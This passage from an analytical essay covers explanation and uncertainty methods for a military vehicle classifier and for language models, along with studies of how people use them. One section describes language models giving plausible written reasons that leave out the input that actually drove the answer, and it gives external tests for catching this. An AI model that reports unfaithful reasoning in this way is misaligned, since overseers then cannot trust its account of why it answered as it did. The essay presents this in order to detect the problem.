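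4. It adds up the scores for each class. At the start of training, similarity to a class's own prototypes has a weight of 1 and similarity to other classes' prototypes has a weight of -0.5. Training later adjusts these weights.

In one of the paper's examples, a photo of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 for similarity to the head of that species and 1.447 for similarity to the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

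For C, suppose that the striped side scores 4.0 against a prototype from a tank, the front wheel scores 1.5 against a prototype from a truck, and nothing else matches. With the starting weights, the total for "tank" is 4.0 - 0.75 = 3.25 and the total for "truck" is 1.5 - 2.0 = -0.5. The analyst can see that the label depends on one striped panel, and can work out that without it the totals would be -0.75 and 1.5, changing the label to "truck". No heat map of an ordinary network allows that calculation. It is faithful here because the network performs the same calculation to choose the label.

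The analyst still can't see why the two panels match. The network measures distance using learned features, so the panels might count as similar because of their stripes, shape or lighting. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) offers a method for explaining the prototypes, but this adds an explanation to a model that was supposed to be understandable without one.

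Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet is about as accurate as the same kind of network without prototypes on photos of birds and cars. This weakens the reply that images require black boxes but doesn't defeat it, since cars in civilian photos are much easier to recognize than distant vehicles that an enemy is trying to hide, and Rudin says that prototype networks are harder to train. Her burden of proof seems reasonable for a tool that works on tables of named features, such as one that predicts vehicle breakdowns. For the camera, it seems fairer to ask developers to try a prototype network and report how much accuracy they lose.

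Rudin also concedes that ordinary explanations can expose some problems. She cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine. This closely resembles the camouflage problem. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed it. A crude explanation can be enough when the cue is as obviously irrelevant as a printed word, particularly when it is set apart in a corner of the image.

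### Written reasons from language models

Explanations from language models are the easiest to read and probably the hardest to check. Many of these models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of reasoning, before they answer. Each piece of text a model generates depends on the text before it, so these steps can influence the answer, and the model may be unable to get a long calculation right without them. But the steps are not a record of the calculations inside the network, and something in the input can affect the answer without appearing in them.

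Suppose the analyst gives a language model the image of C along with a partner's report that mentions tanks in the area. The model answers "tank" and cites the low hull and a long barrel. If the answer came from the partner's report, the stated reasoning is unfaithful, even if every sentence sounds sensible. Training doesn't necessarily prevent this. Language models learn from text in which people give respectable reasons for their conclusions. When developers then reward correct answers, the reward is the same whether or not the written steps led to the answer.

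The analyst or a developer can test for this from the outside. They can remove the partner's report and ask again several times, since answers may vary by chance. If the answer usually changes to "truck" and the original reasoning never mentioned the report, the reasoning left out a cause. They can also alter the written steps or cut them short. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on those steps. Like the randomisation tests for heat maps, these tests change something that should matter and check whether the result changes too. But people can only remove an influence they suspect, so nobody would test for stripes without some reason to suspect the paint.

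Preece and Cerutti anticipated part of this problem in 2019, when they proposed that explanations for coalition operations should have several layers. The first layer would be tied to the model's internal states so that the explanation is not purely an after-the-fact rationalisation. A chain of reasoning is not tied to these states unless developers add a link.

An unfaithful reason can still be a good argument. If the model cites a long barrel and the analyst looks again and finds one, that is evidence of a tank, however the model reached its answer. But the analyst learns little from it about the model's error boundary. For premise 3, the analyst needs to know why the model gave this answer, and evidence that the answer is right doesn't show that.

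### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Druce and colleagues used StarCraft II, a strategy video game, to test explanations on people. In a small custom version, the player defended a base with two groups of five marines and could either control both groups or hand one to an AI. Each participant had played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours. The researchers made the AI fail in about a third of the rounds, always in particular situations. For example, if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines, the AI's marines walked towards the enemy without attacking.

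The researchers measured how well participants performed alone, with the AI, and with the AI after studying explanations of its recorded actions. The explanations named the factors behind each action, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map. After studying them, participants had a better idea of when the AI would fail and scored higher. The researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement without explanations. Some participants not only chose when to use the AI but also positioned their own marines to lure enemies out of the corner that triggered the failure.

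The paper doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the gains, so the result is hard to assess. It does describe how hard it was to change people's minds. Some participants decided after a few failures that the AI was terrible and were reluctant to use it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. They might also have rejected the explanation that a classifier identifies tanks by their paint.

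Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) report a less encouraging result in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, from experiments with 1,626 participants. They noticed that explanations seemed to help in earlier studies mainly because the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87% and the two together 75%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised the team's score, and using the AI alone would have raised it further.

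The new experiments therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. In two tasks, people judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 84% of them. In the third, they answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and the AI was right on 65%. Each condition had about 100 people. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and some groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was usually a set of highlighted words that had influenced the AI. For the LSAT, it was a short written argument.

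On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words supporting the recommended answer. That difference was not statistically significant, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were obvious to most people, who learned to rely on it less.

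One of the researchers picked out convincing phrases by hand for some of the reviews. Participants found these more useful than the automatic highlights, but their decisions were no better. For the LSAT questions, a researcher wrote a supporting argument for every answer choice, including the wrong ones, so there was always a reasonable-sounding case for the AI's answer. Language models raise the same concern because they can produce such arguments in seconds.

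The StarCraft and review results are compatible because the explanations gave different kinds of information. In StarCraft, they described how the AI behaved, and a participant who worked out the rule behind a failure could use it in every later round. In the review task, the highlighted words supported one answer to one question, and the next review had different words. Of the participants whose comments the researchers analysed, 138 said they had used the explanations, but only 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning.

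Explanations also had little to add in the review tasks. The AI made eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews, and seven of them were in the half where its confidence was lower, so a participant could catch most errors by being careful whenever confidence was low. Only one review in each set was a confident mistake, which is what C may be, so the experiment provides very little evidence about the case where the analyst most needs an explanation. The StarCraft comparison favors explanations more, because participants saw them in an interface that also displayed the AI's estimate of its own performance. Some of the gain may have come from that display.

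The StarCraft failures were also unusually easy to explain because the researchers had planted them. The same team had earlier tried and failed to get sensible explanations from an AI that played the Atari game Amidar and appeared to dodge enemies skilfully. Its score collapsed when they removed the enemies or made other small changes, and they concluded that it had memorised good moves for familiar situations without learning any general rule. Premise 3 assumes that an AI has something coherent to show, which is not always true. The developers discovered the weakness by investigating the failed explanations, but a user in the middle of an operation could hardly do the same.

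More recent studies don't change this picture much. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), 15 people used an AI adviser on loan applications. Average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 without explanations to 4.22 with explanations that people could question. The study had fewer than four people per condition, and it reports how much they trusted the AI, not whether they made better decisions. Participants were also more accepting of a deliberately flawed AI when they could follow its reasoning, which is worrying if anything. The skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues can't show whether heat maps helped or hurt, because it had no group without them.

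The analyst's situation resembles both experiments. As in StarCraft, the error on C follows a simple rule that an explanation could reveal. But the analyst would see the explanation while doing other work, perhaps with no more than the roughly 17 seconds that people spent on each review. The StarCraft participants had a guided tutorial, read explanations aloud and discussed what they meant. Under premise 2, coalition analysts will have little chance to do anything like that. Explanations may therefore be most useful before an operation, when developers or a partner's staff have time to study them. If they find that the classifier relies on stripes, they can tell the analyst in one sentence.

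## How uncertainty estimates are computed

The vehicle classifier already gives a percentage with each label, such as "tank, 95%". The way neural networks calculate this percentage does not guarantee that it will fall when an input is unfamiliar, so premise 4 (uncertainty estimates show what the system has not learned) may not hold without special methods.

### Why the ordinary score is not enough

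The network first produces a raw score $z$ for each vehicle type. The softmax function then turns the raw scores into percentages:

$$p_{\text{tank}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{tank}}}}{e^{z_{\text{tank}}} + e^{z_{\text{truck}}}}$$

Raw scores of 9 and 6 give 95% for "tank", and so do raw scores of 3 and 0, because the percentage depends only on the difference between the scores. The first pair might come from an image with many features that the network associates with tanks, and the second from an image with hardly any, but the analyst would see the same percentage. The percentages also have to add up to 100%, so they cannot indicate that the image shows neither object.

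*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) demonstrates the problem with an image of a handwritten 1 that is gradually rotated. A standard network labelled it correctly at small angles, but labelled it a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, giving these wrong labels quite high probabilities. The new camouflage on D could have the same effect, because training has not taught the network how to handle the pattern, which may push the raw scores far apart in either direction.

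### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the labels to which it gives 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. To check this, developers run the classifier on labelled test images, group the results by confidence and count the correct labels in each group. For the 1,000 vehicles in the earlier example, of which the classifier labels 895 correctly, the result might look like this:

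| Confidence | Vehicles | Labelled correctly | Share correct | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 570 | 95% | 4 |
| 90% | 300 | 255 | 85% | 5 |
| 60% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 10 |

The classifier is overconfident in the top two rows and underconfident in the last. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average of the gaps, weighted by each row's share of the vehicles. Here it is 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.9 percentage points. Developers can reduce this error without retraining the network by adding a correction that turns 99% into 95%, 90% into 85% and 60% into 70%.

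Good calibration is still compatible with useless estimates, since a classifier that gave all 1,000 labels the same 89.5% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. An average can also hide a weak spot. Suppose 25 of the 600 vehicles in the top row wear the confusing camouflage and the classifier is right on 10 of them. The corrected figure of 95% is accurate for the row as a whole and far too high for those 25. And the test can't cover D, because no test image has that paint. (Calibration often gets worse when the data change, which is a separate problem.)

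A single percentage also doesn't show whether the uncertainty is aleatoric (the image is ambiguous) or epistemic (the network lacks relevant data). Most of the methods below are designed to separate the two.

### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train for the same task from different random starting points. The networks all learn to fit the same photographs, so they should agree on familiar vehicles. They may disagree on an unfamiliar vehicle because the training data don't determine the answer.

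Suppose the analyst has an ensemble of four networks. For a familiar vehicle at an awkward angle, every network gives "tank" a probability of 50%. For D, two networks give 95% and two give 5%. The average is 50% in both cases, but the networks' estimates differ only for D.

Entropy puts a number on this. For two labels, it runs from 0 bits when one label is certain to 1 bit when both are equally likely. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, and the average of the networks' individual entropies is the aleatoric part. The difference is the epistemic part:

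$$\text{epistemic} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Here $M$ is the number of networks, $p_m$ is the prediction of network $m$ and $\bar{p}$ is the average prediction. At the awkward angle, the epistemic part is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For D, each network's prediction is quite confident, with an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the epistemic part is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

An ensemble probably wouldn't help with C. All four networks learned from photographs in which the striped vehicles were tanks, so all four may well rely on stripes and agree that this striped truck is a tank. The networks disagree only when they generalize differently to cases missing from the training data.

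Bayesian methods have a similar logic. They assign a probability to each of many possible settings of the network's weights, based on how well it fits the training data and how plausible it seemed beforehand. Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. One approximation that takes little computation is dropout, in which developers run the same image through the network several times with different units randomly switched off and treat the spread of the answers as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

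Tomsett and colleagues point out that the estimates depend on the approximation and on the assumptions made before training. The repeated runs also require more computation. Four networks need about four times as much as one, which is a drawback on the low-power devices that a coalition would put near the front.

### Distance from the training data

D is a problem because it is unlike the training images, so a more direct approach is to measure that difference. Developers compare the lists of numbers that the network computes to represent each image. They don't compare pixels because a familiar tank at dusk differs from its daytime photograph in almost every pixel.

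A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two features both average 10 among the tanks in the training data, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. If a new vehicle scores 14 on both, it is four standard deviations from the average on the first feature but only one on the second. For a vehicle with description $z$ and a vehicle type with average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (which records how the features vary, alone and together), the distance is $\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$. If the vehicle is far from every known type, the analyst gets a warning.

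This takes one network and little extra computation, but it works only if the network's description still contains whatever is new about the vehicle. A network that has learned to separate tanks from trucks may have discarded everything that didn't help with that, and D could then be placed in the middle of the tanks. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) favours a Mahalanobis score for detecting unfamiliar images and argues against center loss, a training technique that pulls all images of one class into a tight cluster.

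Gaussian processes also base their uncertainty on how similar a new input is to earlier ones. They avoid some of these difficulties on small problems but, according to Tomsett and colleagues, are hard to scale to inputs with as many dimensions as images.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the analyst a list of possible labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In its simplest form, it works like this:

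1. Developers set aside some labelled images that the network did not train on, say 99.
2. For each image, they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label.
3. They sort the scores and take the 90th lowest. (With $n$ images and a permitted error rate of $a$, they take the score at position $(n+1)(1-a)$, rounded up.) Suppose this score is 0.60.
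4. For each new vehicle, the system lists every type with a probability of at least 1 − 0.60 = 40%.

If the network assigns 97% to "tank" and 3% to "truck", the vehicle gets the list {tank}, while a split of 55% and 45% gives {tank, truck}. The lists will contain the true type at least 90% of the time, even if the network is poor, because a poor network produces longer lists.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new vehicle comes from the same source as the 99 set-aside images, so that any of the 100 could equally well have been the new one. D breaks this assumption because its paint did not exist when developers collected the images. If D is a truck but the network gives it a 97% probability of being a tank, the analyst sees a single wrong label with a 90% guarantee attached.

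Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to the average across all vehicles, not to each kind of vehicle. If the lists were right for 95% of the 900 ordinary vehicles and 45% of the 100 camouflaged ones, they would be right for exactly 90% overall. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, measured this gap using data that included a probability for every possible label of every input. On one set of images, four conformal methods all covered the correct label about 90% of the time overall, but their coverage reached 90% for only 74 to 79% of individual images. On synthetic data, it reached 90% for 61 to 64% of inputs.

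With only two possible vehicle types, a list of both just shows that the system could not rule either out. A list is more informative when the system narrows 20 types down to two similar tanks. Neither list shows the analyst whether another photograph would help.

### Evidential deep learning

In work funded by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, Sensoy and colleagues proposed a way to separate ambiguity from ignorance with less computation. One of them, Kaplan of the Army laboratory, later co-wrote the 2020 coalition paper, which calls the approach promising.

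The method needs only one network and one run per image. The network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$, zero or more, for each of $K$ classes, and the rest is arithmetic:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k, \qquad \hat{p}_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

The expected probability of class $k$ is $\hat{p}_k$, and $u$ is the uncertainty. Adding 1 to each $e_k$ makes all classes equally likely when there is no evidence. The $\alpha_k$ values also define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible different probabilities are. For example, the chance that a vehicle is a truck might plausibly lie between 92% and 99%. More evidence makes the distribution narrower. The formulas come from subjective logic, which is a system for reasoning with uncertain opinions, and it can also combine reports from several sensors.

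| Vehicle | Evidence (truck, tank) | Alphas | S | Probability of "truck" | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | (38, 0) | (39, 1) | 40 | 97.5% | 0.05 |
| Familiar vehicle, awkward angle | (19, 19) | (20, 20) | 40 | 50% | 0.05 |
| D, if the method works | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| C, a striped truck | (0, 38) | (1, 39) | 40 | 2.5% | 0.05 |

The network outputs a probability of 50% for both the awkward angle and D, but the analyst should respond to them differently. For the awkward angle, the network has plenty of evidence that points both ways, so the analyst should ask for a view from another side. For D, the network has no evidence. Another photograph of the same paint probably won't help, so the analyst should identify the vehicle by other means.

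*A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) also describes a case where one class is ahead but there is little evidence. For example, evidence of (2, 0) gives "truck" a probability of 75%, with u = 0.5.

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a study of two-class models, measures uncertainty by the standard deviation of the distribution instead of u. The standard deviation is 0.02 for the ordinary truck, 0.08 for the awkward angle and 0.29 for D. The first two have the same u but different standard deviations, so an analyst comparing two systems would need to know which measure each one displays.

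The last row of the table shows the serious problem. The classifier has learned to associate stripes with "tank", so it assigns strong evidence to the wrong label, and u has the same low value as for the ordinary truck.

The training process shows why. For each training image, the network tries to minimise the following quantity, in which $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[(y_k - \hat{p}_k)^2 + \frac{\hat{p}_k(1-\hat{p}_k)}{S+1}\right]$$

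If the image shows a truck, the loss is 0.002 for evidence of (38, 0), 0.67 for no evidence and 1.90 for evidence of (0, 38). Training therefore penalizes a confident error more than an output of no evidence. Sensoy and colleagues add a further penalty that shrinks evidence for incorrect labels. But both penalties apply only to images in the training data. In the researchers' example, a network learns that a large circle is evidence for the digit 0, and has to learn from images of sixes that the circle can be misleading. If there are too few sixes, the network may keep producing evidence for 0 when shown a six. The vehicle classifier's training data contained no striped trucks, so training could not correct the evidence it produced for them.

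This also happens with methods other than evidential learning. The ensemble would probably agree on C, the distance measure would place it among the tanks, and conformal prediction would list only "tank".

In early tests, Sensoy and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. They also trained networks on five classes of small photographs and tested them on five others. In both tests, the evidential network was much more uncertain about the unfamiliar images than the alternatives were, including dropout and an ensemble, and it was about as accurate on familiar images. These results may not carry over to D, an ordinary vehicle in new paint, because letters differ from digits far more than D differs from familiar vehicles.

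### Whether evidential uncertainty is epistemic

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as relevant data accumulate and eventually disappear. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, argue that evidential uncertainty doesn't do this. They proved that, under a wide class of evidential training methods, the network aims at a fixed target that has nothing to do with the amount of data. In the simplest version, the target for each class is

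$$\alpha_k = 1 + \nu \, p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the true probability of the class for that image and $\nu$ is a number that follows from a setting the developers choose. The $p_k$ add up to 1, so S is always $K + \nu$. With two vehicle types and $\nu = 38$, every familiar image ends up with S = 40 and u = 0.05, whether the developers trained on a thousand photographs or a million. If they choose $\nu = 98$ instead, u falls to 0.02 and the network has learned nothing new. The 2018 method has no such simple formula, but Shen and colleagues say that a similar argument applies to it. When they trained evidential networks on increasing amounts of real data, accuracy rose and the epistemic estimate stayed almost constant.

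Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared evidential estimates with how much an ordinary network's predictions would vary if it were retrained on new training sets of the same size. Collecting these sets is impossible in an operation but easy with simulated data, so they generated 100 for a two-class problem and trained a network on each. The spread of the 100 predictions showed how much uncertainty a single training set leaves.

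The evidential networks' uncertainty estimates did not match the reference. Under one common form of training without a regulariser (a penalty for too much certainty), the networks became almost completely certain. With the penalty, their uncertainty depended on how strong the penalty was and still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training data as a whole.

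Both groups accept that the estimates can be useful for ranking. If u is higher for D than for A, the analyst learns which label to doubt, even though the values themselves are arbitrary. Shen and colleagues think the methods are best understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Detecting such inputs would be enough for much of the vehicle example. To use the methods this way, somebody has to test each classifier to find a sensible warning level, because u = 0.3 might mean quite different things for the analyst's own classifier and a partner's.

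In reply, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) say in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* that u measures "distributional" uncertainty, which concerns the label probabilities for one image given one fixed network. They concede that u leaves out uncertainty about the network's weights, which an ensemble captures, and that it does not fall to zero with unlimited data. In their tests on increasingly corrupted images, u closely followed two other measures of distributional uncertainty, while the disagreement within an ensemble followed a different trend. The match between u and the other two measures is weaker support than it seems, because all three are computed from the same alphas and shrink roughly in proportion to 1/S.

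The revised method seems better at detecting unfamiliar images. When a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles had to pick out pictures of house numbers, it scored 92.6 out of 100 using u, compared with 79.1 for the original method.

Other recent work is divided over the theory. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) claims a basis in statistical learning theory for the standard design. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which infers the relevance of search results from users' clicks, accepts the criticism and uses evidential learning as a heuristic. The second position seems easier to defend on current evidence.

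*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) identifies a different weakness, which affects retraining. When a network finds no evidence for any class, the signal that normally adjusts its weights vanishes. If the classifier correctly outputs (0, 0) for D, and the coalition then labels D and adds it to the training data, the network may be unable to learn from the image it most needs. Liu and colleagues describe an existing variant that is meant to avoid this by rewarding evidence for the correct class.

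Shen and colleagues' remedy uses several networks, but only during training. Developers train each one on a different random part of the data, then train a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. In the study's tests, this was among the best methods for detecting both unfamiliar images and wrong labels. Training takes more computation, but the device near the front runs only one network. This seems worthwhile for a coalition that can train its models before an operation.

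### How the methods compare

Hofman and colleagues ran many of these methods through the same tests. In one, a network trained on a large collection of everyday photographs could decline to label the images about which it was most uncertain. If the uncertainty estimates are good, these should mostly be images it would have mislabeled. Some methods beat a single ordinary network, but it was highly competitive, and the two evidential methods did consistently worse.

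Ensembles clearly beat the single network, however, at detecting images from outside the training data, such as close-ups of textures. The evidential methods were again among the worst, in contrast to the good results on small pictures, although Hofman and colleagues tested the original 2018 method and one other, not the revision by Liu and colleagues. Textures also differ much more from everyday photographs than D does from other vehicles, so even the ensembles' success may not carry over to new camouflage.

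If the coalition's staff have time to label only 1,000 new images, epistemic uncertainty should in theory identify the ones from which the network would learn most. In tests on two sets of tabular data, however, most methods did no better than random selection, and none beat an ordinary network that selected the examples where its top two probabilities were closest. Epistemic uncertainty was consistently a worse guide than total uncertainty. On small photographs, ensembles did better, but mainly because they were more accurate to begin with.

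These results favour using an ensemble for the vehicle classifier where the hardware allows it, or a single network trained to imitate one. They also suggest keeping the ordinary percentage, after calibration, because it is good at finding doubtful labels among familiar images. An analyst might reasonably want both figures, one measuring ambiguity and the other unfamiliarity.

### Language models

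A language model that answers in sentences doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels, so most of these methods don't apply directly. Developers can estimate its uncertainty from three main sources.

The model's token probabilities come closest to the classifier's percentages. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the analyst asks for a one-word answer, the probability of "tank" is easy to interpret, and developers can check its calibration in the usual way. The probability of a longer answer is harder to interpret because the same answer can be phrased in many ways. If an answer has twenty tokens with a probability of 95% each, their joint probability is only 36%, even if the answer is certainly true.

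Measuring agreement between repeated answers avoids that problem. Suppose the analyst asks the same question ten times and gets "tank" four times, "it is a tank" three times, "a battle tank" once and "truck" twice. If every wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is 1.85 bits. Semantic entropy, one of two such methods in Hofman and colleagues' package, first uses another model to group answers that mean the same thing. With eight answers for tank and two for truck, the entropy falls to 0.72 bits. The other method, spectral entropy, uses the similarity between answers without grouping them.

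Agreement between answers can also help separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In a technique called input clarification, the system produces several more precise versions of the question, such as "What is the vehicle on the left?" and "What is the vehicle on the right?", and answers each one several times. If the answers agree within each version but differ between versions, the original question was ambiguous. If answers to the same version still differ, the model probably lacks knowledge.

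This method requires generating ten answers instead of one and comparing them. Like an ensemble, a language model can be consistently wrong. If every prompt includes a partner's mistaken report of tanks in the area, all ten answers may be "tank" and the entropy will be zero.

The simplest option is to ask the model how confident it is. This works even when the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, and "90% sure" is easy to read. But the model generates that figure in the same way as the rest of its text, so it may not match the token probabilities or the share of repeated answers that agree. Developers need to test whether the figure is reliable, using questions like those the analyst will ask. They can count how many of the "90% sure" answers are right and record the results in the same kind of table as the classifier's percentages.

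Hofman and colleagues' benchmark covers images and tables, and they included language models only as a demonstration, so it does not rank these approaches. For short questions with a fixed set of answers, token probabilities seem the natural starting point where available. For written assessments, agreement in meaning among several answers has the better rationale, provided the analyst can wait for the model to generate them. Relying on stated confidence alone would be a mistake before anyone has checked it on the task.

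## How people use uncertainty estimates

An accurate uncertainty estimate may not help, because the analyst still has to decide how to act on it. Premise 6 is that people under pressure can use both explanations and uncertainty estimates. A weaker version of this claim is that people under less pressure make better decisions when they see an accurate uncertainty estimate without an explanation.

### Identification aids on rifles

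Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises Canadian military research on a device that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. A unit on the rifle sends a laser signal towards a person. If that person's helmet carries a working transponder, it replies, and the soldier knows the person is a friend. Without a reply, the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

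The chance that someone who doesn't reply is an enemy depends on how many friends' transponders are broken, but the soldier sees the same thing on the device regardless. Suppose a soldier meets 50 enemies and 50 friends. If 40 of the friends' transponders work, 60 people don't reply, and 83% of them are enemies. If only 25 work, 75 people don't reply, and 67% of them are enemies.

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) describes a live-fire experiment in which 12 military police soldiers wore goggles that dimmed their vision by different amounts. Their rifles had an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable. The aid's reliability strongly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot at, and the size of the effect depended on how well they could see. Neither reliability nor vision significantly affected how many threats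 they missed.

In the Canadian project, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable the aid is. Participants did a simulated version of the task, and the researchers inferred reliance from when they fired. They used two measures from signal detection theory. If $H$ is the share of enemies a person shoots at, $F$ is the share of friends, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

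$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The first measure, sensitivity, is how well the person tells enemies from friends. The second, response bias, is how reluctant they are to shoot. Someone who shoots at 84% of enemies and 16% of friends has about the same sensitivity as someone who shoots at 50% of enemies and 2% of friends, but the second person is much more reluctant to shoot. The researchers could calculate the best response bias for a given aid reliability, share of enemies and set of penalties for mistakes, and see whether participants relied on the aid too much or too little.

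Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. According to Bryant, their trust and reliance became appropriate when the researchers told them the true figure. People who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and people who trusted it more tended to rely on it more, but beliefs about its reliability were not closely related to reliance. In a second experiment, changing how the aid was switched on and how it gave its answer affected trust but generally not reliance, which is another reason to be wary of trust ratings.

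This is good evidence that a single accurate number can improve decisions. But the number described the aid as a whole, so participants could use it to judge how readily to shoot after a missing reply, but not to tell which of the figures that had not replied was a friend. Telling the analyst that the classifier is right on 89.5% of vehicles has the same limitation. The researchers also knew the true reliability because they had set it. In an operation, it would depend on how many transponders were working that day, which probably nobody would know.

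Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then compared ways of displaying the aid's reliability. Participants were better at telling friends from enemies when a graphic faded as reliability fell, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when one display combined the identification with its reliability. For the vehicle analyst, this would favour fading the word "tank" over showing a percentage in the corner of the screen. Perhaps a fading label takes less effort to read and leaves more attention for the target.

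An increase in sensitivity is the more valuable of the two results, because people often respond to uncertainty by changing only their bias. Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, had participants play an infantry soldier in a simulation where some friends or enemies had unreliable identifying features. Participants became much more reluctant to fire when friends were harder to recognise, and slightly less reluctant when enemies were harder to recognise. Their sensitivity didn't change. The uncertainty was in the targets, and the simulation displayed no confidence figures, but an analyst who sees many low percentages could react in the same way and reject more labels, both correct and incorrect.

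### Confidence in individual outputs

A confidence figure that changes from case to case can, in principle, show people which outputs to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, tested such a figure with 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator. A neural network advised them about ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail require nearly opposite responses, so following wrong advice can make things worse. Half the pilots knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence figure change during the flight.

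The pilots who saw the changing confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the system's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. They were professionals doing a realistic task, so the result is more relevant to the military case than most. But the pilots could feel how the aircraft responded, while an analyst usually gets no such sign that a truck has been mislabelled.

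Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) reported a more mixed result from a study in which participants judged from census data, with an AI's help, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), confidence scores in that study brought people's trust closer to the AI's performance but were not enough on their own to improve the joint decisions, partly because those decisions also depend on whether people have enough knowledge that the AI lacks to make up for its errors.

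The vehicle classifier shows how little there may be to gain. Earlier, its 1,000 labels fell into three confidence groups, and a correction gave these accurate figures of 95%, 85% and 70%. Suppose the analyst working alone is right on 80% of the vehicles in each group:

| What the analyst does | Labels right (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 895 |
| Judges only the 100 vehicles at 70% | 905 |
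| Judges the 400 vehicles at 70% or 85% | 890 |

If the analyst makes perfect use of perfectly calibrated confidence figures, the team gains ten correct labels. If the analyst is slightly too suspicious and checks every label below 90%, the team does worse than if it had accepted them all. Even with perfect use, the gain disappears if the analyst is only as accurate as the classifier on the 100 vehicles at 70%.

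*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2024), led by Marusich of the US Army's laboratory, reports more favourable results. In two online experiments, people made better decisions when they saw AI predictions with calibrated uncertainty for each case than when they saw the predictions alone. In the second experiment, several different ways of displaying the uncertainty helped. Marusich and colleagues cite this work as evidence that visualised uncertainty can improve people's accuracy and make their confidence match it more closely.

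Accurate uncertainty estimates can therefore improve decisions, at least in some tasks. But outperforming people who see only the AI's predictions is a fairly weak test, since accepting every prediction might outperform them too. The uncertainty estimates in the 2024 experiments were also well calibrated, and nobody can guarantee that for D.

Uncertainty estimates seem especially unlikely to help people when images are ambiguous. Nizri and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Barbosa and colleagues in which people saw an AI's probabilities for the animals in photographs. The probabilities did not significantly improve trust calibration, especially when the animals were hard to tell apart, and sometimes they made people more sceptical.

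### Learning to correct a misleading figure

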